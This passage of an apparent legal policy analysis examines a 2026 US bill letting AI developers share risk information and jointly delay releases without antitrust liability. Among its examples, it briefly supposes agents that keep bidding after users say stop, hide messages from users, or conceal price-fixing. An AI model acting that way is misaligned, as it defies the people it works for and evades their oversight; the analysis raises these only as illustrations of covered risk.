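- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system by someone with the authority to do so
- autonomous self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms or benefits one of the four countries

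Loss of control is probably the widest category. It covers loss of control by an ordinary user as well as by a developer or a government, and the bill does not require the loss to endanger anyone else.

The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a large developer could lend a startup the computers it needs to test a model. In 2025, Felstead listed such pooling among the forms of cooperation that could keep safety work from losing out when resources are short.

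The bill would also let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the release, use, development or training of AI. This would cover the coordinated pause that a court might otherwise hold illegal per se, as well as less drastic steps, such as agreeing to give the government more time to review new models before release. A recent executive order asks developers for 30 days. Just Security points out that several companies might be willing to offer more, but not if their competitors could release first.

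Before they delay or limit anything, the companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. They don't need approval and don't have to wait, so they could suspend a release the same day they file the notice.

The notice stays secret, unlike a joint venture notice, and the government may use it only to seek an injunction. Secrecy makes sense for a flaw attackers could exploit. But customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a product they were paying for. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the department to publish each notice once the danger has passed.

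### What the companies would have to prove

To qualify for the exemption, companies must have acted for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill still allows other purposes to account for an "insubstantial part" of the action, but it doesn't specify how much that is.

Suppose two developers delay a model for 60 days because it can write dangerous malware. If their engineers need only 20 days to fix the problem and the companies use the other 40 to catch up on marketing, the exemption should not apply. The case is harder if the engineers need all 60 days and the companies also save $50 million on computing. A company can benefit from a delay without having delayed for that reason, but an email welcoming the savings could suggest that they were a motive.

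The companies bear the burden of proving that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit employees from using it for other purposes. For example, an engineer who learns of a flaw in a competitor's model could use the warning to check her own company's model, but should not pass it to the sales team.

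The exemption is an affirmative defence, which a defendant usually has to prove with evidence after the plaintiff's case has survived a motion to dismiss. A company could therefore spend years exchanging documents before it won. Felstead argues that the prospect of such litigation deters companies from cooperating even when they might win. The bill would improve their chances of winning, but they could still face long lawsuits, and could still owe treble damages if they failed to prove the defence.

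The exemption should protect companies from most state antitrust claims as well as federal ones, because the bill borrows its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 cybersecurity act, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law. A state could still argue that its stricter rule conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the definition.

### A ban on price fixing that covers only information sharing

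The sponsors' one-page summary says that price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. But the bill's clause on these practices refers only to the part of the exemption that protects information and assistance, and doesn't mention agreements to delay or limit AI. The clause also rules out exchanges of price or cost information.

This is probably deliberate, because two earlier drafts had the same limit. A ban on boycotts could also defeat the purpose of protecting agreements to withhold a model from certain customers, because such agreements can look very much like boycotts.

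Suppose three developers suspect that a research firm is passing their models' answers to a Chinese competitor. The bill's protection for sharing information lets them warn each other but does not permit them to boycott the firm. If they file a notice first, they could argue that refusing to serve the firm is a protected limit on the "use" of their models. If they cut the firm off and their suspicion is wrong, it loses three suppliers at once and can't read the notice to find out why.

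Developers could even argue that a high minimum price limits the use of a dangerous capability. A court would probably reject this, because restricting access would work better, a higher price also earns the companies money, and courts tend to read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Still, customers would depend on the purpose test for protection, since the clause on price fixing would not apply. Congress could close most of the gap by extending the bans on price fixing and market allocation to delay agreements. It could then allow joint refusals to supply only in response to a specific threat.

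### When the government could stop an agreement

The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block an injunction if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, delaying a model that attackers could misuse might increase those risks if hospitals needed the model to find flaws in their own systems.

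Under the bill, the attorney general could not stop a sincere safety agreement just because it did too much harm to competition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier draft that Latta offered in June, would have let the attorney general or the FTC seek an injunction if the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". A Senate version of July 13 kept that test but removed the FTC's role. The bill introduced on July 23 dropped the test as well. It also explicitly protects agreements to delay AI, whereas the drafts protected only exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate such delays.

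As a result, the bill does not require a restriction to go no further than necessary. If developers agree to a twelve-month delay when two months would be enough to fix a model, the attorney general would have to argue that the extra ten months reveal another purpose. A judge might accept that argument, but it is harder to prove than that a shorter delay would have worked. The Defense Production Act is stricter because the attorney general must find in advance that no less restrictive agreement would do.

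The safeguards also depend heavily on the antitrust division, whose leadership is unsettled. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division in late June without a formal announcement. Restoring the FTC's role would give a second agency a chance to object.

### The attempt to add it to the defence bill

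Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it. Schiff and Banks filed their July 13 version as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill for 2027. According to the congressional record, the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was on file but had not come up for a vote.

Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The headline suggests that the exemption did not survive, and there is no public sign that it has returned. Congress had apparently still not passed the bill on November 17, when the columnist Todd Tiahrt urged it to do so without measures that would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

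The separate bill has made little visible progress. The House sent its version to the Judiciary Committee the day Latta introduced it, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action in late August. Even if the bill passes, it probably would not help the companies in the subscribers' lawsuit over the September slowdown, because it requires notice before a delay begins.

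### Does bargaining between agents create a covered risk?

Ordinary bargaining between agents, such as haggling over a used bike, falls under none of the six risks, which include helping someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid.

A large commercial failure, such as thousands of agents reacting to each other's offers within seconds and disrupting a payment system, would also be hard to fit within the exemption. The June and July drafts covered damage to critical infrastructure that was likely to affect "national economic security", and American policy treats financial services as critical infrastructure. The bill as introduced leaves out those words, so the developers would have to show a significant threat to security or to public health or safety.

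Loss of control is the risk in the bill that comes closest to covering agent cooperation. An agent that keeps bidding after its user tells it to stop, or hides messages from her, may have substantially reduced her ability to control it. Developers could probably share details of that failure. They could also warn each other about a flaw that lets thieves take over shopping agents. If agents hid a price-fixing scheme from their users, developers could compare ways to detect it, as long as they didn't exchange the sellers' prices or costs.

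An agent that bargains badly is different because its user can still turn it off. An agent that breaks a promise on its user's instructions is also different.

### What the bill would do for the six rules

None of the six rules has the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk, so the bill would not protect the standard as written. The developers could use the exemption only for narrower measures.

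| Rule | Narrower measure that the bill might protect |
|---|---|
| Format rule | Sharing a flaw in the format that lets attackers take over agents |
| Promise rule | None |
| Record rule | Sharing records of agents that escaped their users' control |
| Certification rule | Refusing, after notice, to connect to agents that fail a test for a covered risk |
| Pricing rule | None |
| Timing rule | Delaying, after notice, an agent with a specific dangerous capability |

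The timing rule looks most like the agreements the bill protects, because it delays a release. But it applies to every agent that goes beyond the standard, including one whose only new skill is hiring a bike mechanic. The developers would have to identify the agents that create a covered risk and let the others go on sale.

The certification rule shows how the exemption could harm outsiders. Suppose the developers replace their certificate with one that tests only whether attackers can take over an agent. They then file a notice and agree that their agents will ignore any agent that fails. Because the bill doesn't specify whose AI a company may limit, the developers could argue that it protects a joint refusal to deal with a competitor's agent. The boycott clause would not help a startup whose agent was excluded, because the clause doesn't apply to such agreements.

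The developers would still have to prove that excluding a cheaper competitor was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose. Three companies that handle 80% of purchases made through agents might find that difficult, especially if they wrote the test themselves. Using an independent laboratory and offering a quick retest would strengthen their case. Congress could protect outsiders better by limiting the exemption to restrictions on the companies' own models, with an exception for AI that is actively causing harm.

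Some supporters expect more from the bill than its text provides. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), Google executive John Connell said the bill would help the industry work on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". The bill could protect joint work on a benchmark for whether models help people make biological weapons, but not on one for how well agents keep their promises.

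### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane, who make the main case for the bill in Just Security, had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors. They argue that no company can solve the problem of distillation on its own. If several American developers have models of similar ability, one that restricts access to its model gains little, because a Chinese developer can copy another company's model instead.

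They also argue that time is short. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to 4 to 6 months. Congress passed a law on cyberattacks 20 months after the antitrust agencies issued their 2014 guidance on the subject, and a similar wait would be several times longer than the lead Meserole described.

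Felstead also wants clearer protection for safety work but opposes giving AI companies a general exemption from antitrust law. He favours a narrow mechanism with conditions to stop companies from using it to hide collusion. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested copying the exemption for cybersecurity, as the bill largely does.

In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on which safety cooperation antitrust law already allowed, but by September 2026 Amodei wanted a narrow waiver. Google is the only leading AI developer on the bill sponsors' list of supporters, which also includes the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute.

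Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that legal protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument even for people who doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle, because if companies still stayed silent with that protection, the case for requiring them to share warnings would be stronger.

### Objections and replies

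The Trump administration has accused the companies of "moat-digging", or wanting to protect themselves from competitors. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The accusation is consistent with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's doubts about companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao have similar suspicions.

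A company may sincerely want both a law that binds every developer and permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. The bill is narrower than the exemption the companies reportedly wanted, since it requires a specific risk and makes them prove their purpose. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it doesn't oppose all cooperation.

But the critics are right that the market leaders, the companies best placed to agree on a delay, could also profit from one. Their motives would matter less if an independent official had to confirm the danger, but the bill doesn't require that. Its purpose test helps only after someone learns of the agreement and challenges it.

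The bill could help smaller developers, though they also have reasons to worry about it. They could exchange warnings under the same protection as Google, without first paying for a long legal review. No startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so this could be an improvement. An agreement among the leading developers also wouldn't bind a startup that hadn't joined it.

The bill doesn't require leading developers to share anything with smaller competitors. Three large developers could warn each other about an attack and leave a startup to discover it alone. Startups that build products on the leading developers' models could also suffer if those developers agreed to release new models only to trusted partners at first. A large bank would probably become a trusted partner before a five-person software company did. Congress could require the leading developers to send urgent warnings to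 every affected developer and to choose trusted partners by published security criteria.

Another objection is that existing law is good enough. That may be largely true for warnings about attacks. Schnabel and Crane concede that the 2015 cybersecurity act may not have greatly changed what the law allowed, and that its main benefit was certainty. But the bill would substantially change the law on joint delays, so its supporters need a stronger case there.

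### What the Chamber's panel preferred

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted seven replies from its November panel on special protection for a joint slowdown. Two experts thought no exemption was needed and did not ask for guidance, four preferred guidance to an exemption, and one thought explicit coordination required either an exemption or guidance.

Of the two who did not ask for guidance, one thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. The other wanted the government to regulate AI before harm occurs, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to prevent it themselves.

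The experts who preferred guidance disagreed about how well antitrust law could handle safety. One thought the rule of reason was adequate for legitimate cooperation. Another objected to letting agencies and courts weigh safety against harm to competition at all, partly because they might then be asked to weigh other social and economic goals the same way. A third favoured business review letters but wished for "more confidence" in today's antitrust agencies.

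The panel's doubts about an exemption deserve weight because the panelists come from across the political spectrum. But the Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, so the replies say little about the bill's protections for information sharing, which are much easier to defend.

### Four ways to protect cooperation

Congress and the agencies could protect safety work in several ways, which differ in how quickly companies could act and who could still sue them.

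| Design | Who could still challenge the companies? | How soon could they act? | Who decides what is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Anyone, but the companies win if they prove the defence | At once, or after filing a notice | The companies, subject to later review |
| Agency guidance | Private plaintiffs and states | At once | The companies, within the agencies' guidance |
| Case-by-case clearance | Private plaintiffs and states | Often after months | The companies, after a federal review |
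| Legal duty | Few people, if the companies do only what the law requires | When the duty takes effect | Congress or a regulator |

The agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. Guidance is the easiest option to change, but a later administration can also withdraw it. It would be enough for many joint tests and routine warnings that already carry little antitrust risk.

A statute makes more sense for urgent warnings, because companies need protection from private suits and have no time to ask for clearance. Congress could pass only the information-sharing part of the bill. That would address most of the sponsors' stated concerns about distillation and avoid the harder argument over slowing AI development.

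Joint delays need more supervision. Congress could let developers suspend a release for two weeks after filing a notice, and allow a longer delay only if an official found that the danger was real and that no shorter restriction would work. This would preserve most of the speed the bill allows in an emergency while keeping competitors from deciding in private how long customers should wait.

A legal duty would go further by removing the need for an agreement. For example, Congress could require developers to stop work on any model that could carry out a specified type of cyberattack without help. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Congress would have to define the danger in advance and give someone the means to test for it.

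There is usually no emergency that would justify a broad exemption for an agent cooperation standard, so its developers can wait for a business review letter. Congress could also impose some of the rules directly. If a statute required every agent to prove whom it acts for, developers could comply without making any agreement with each other. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply if they agreed to go further, for example by refusing to deal with agents that met the legal requirement but lacked the developers' own certificate.
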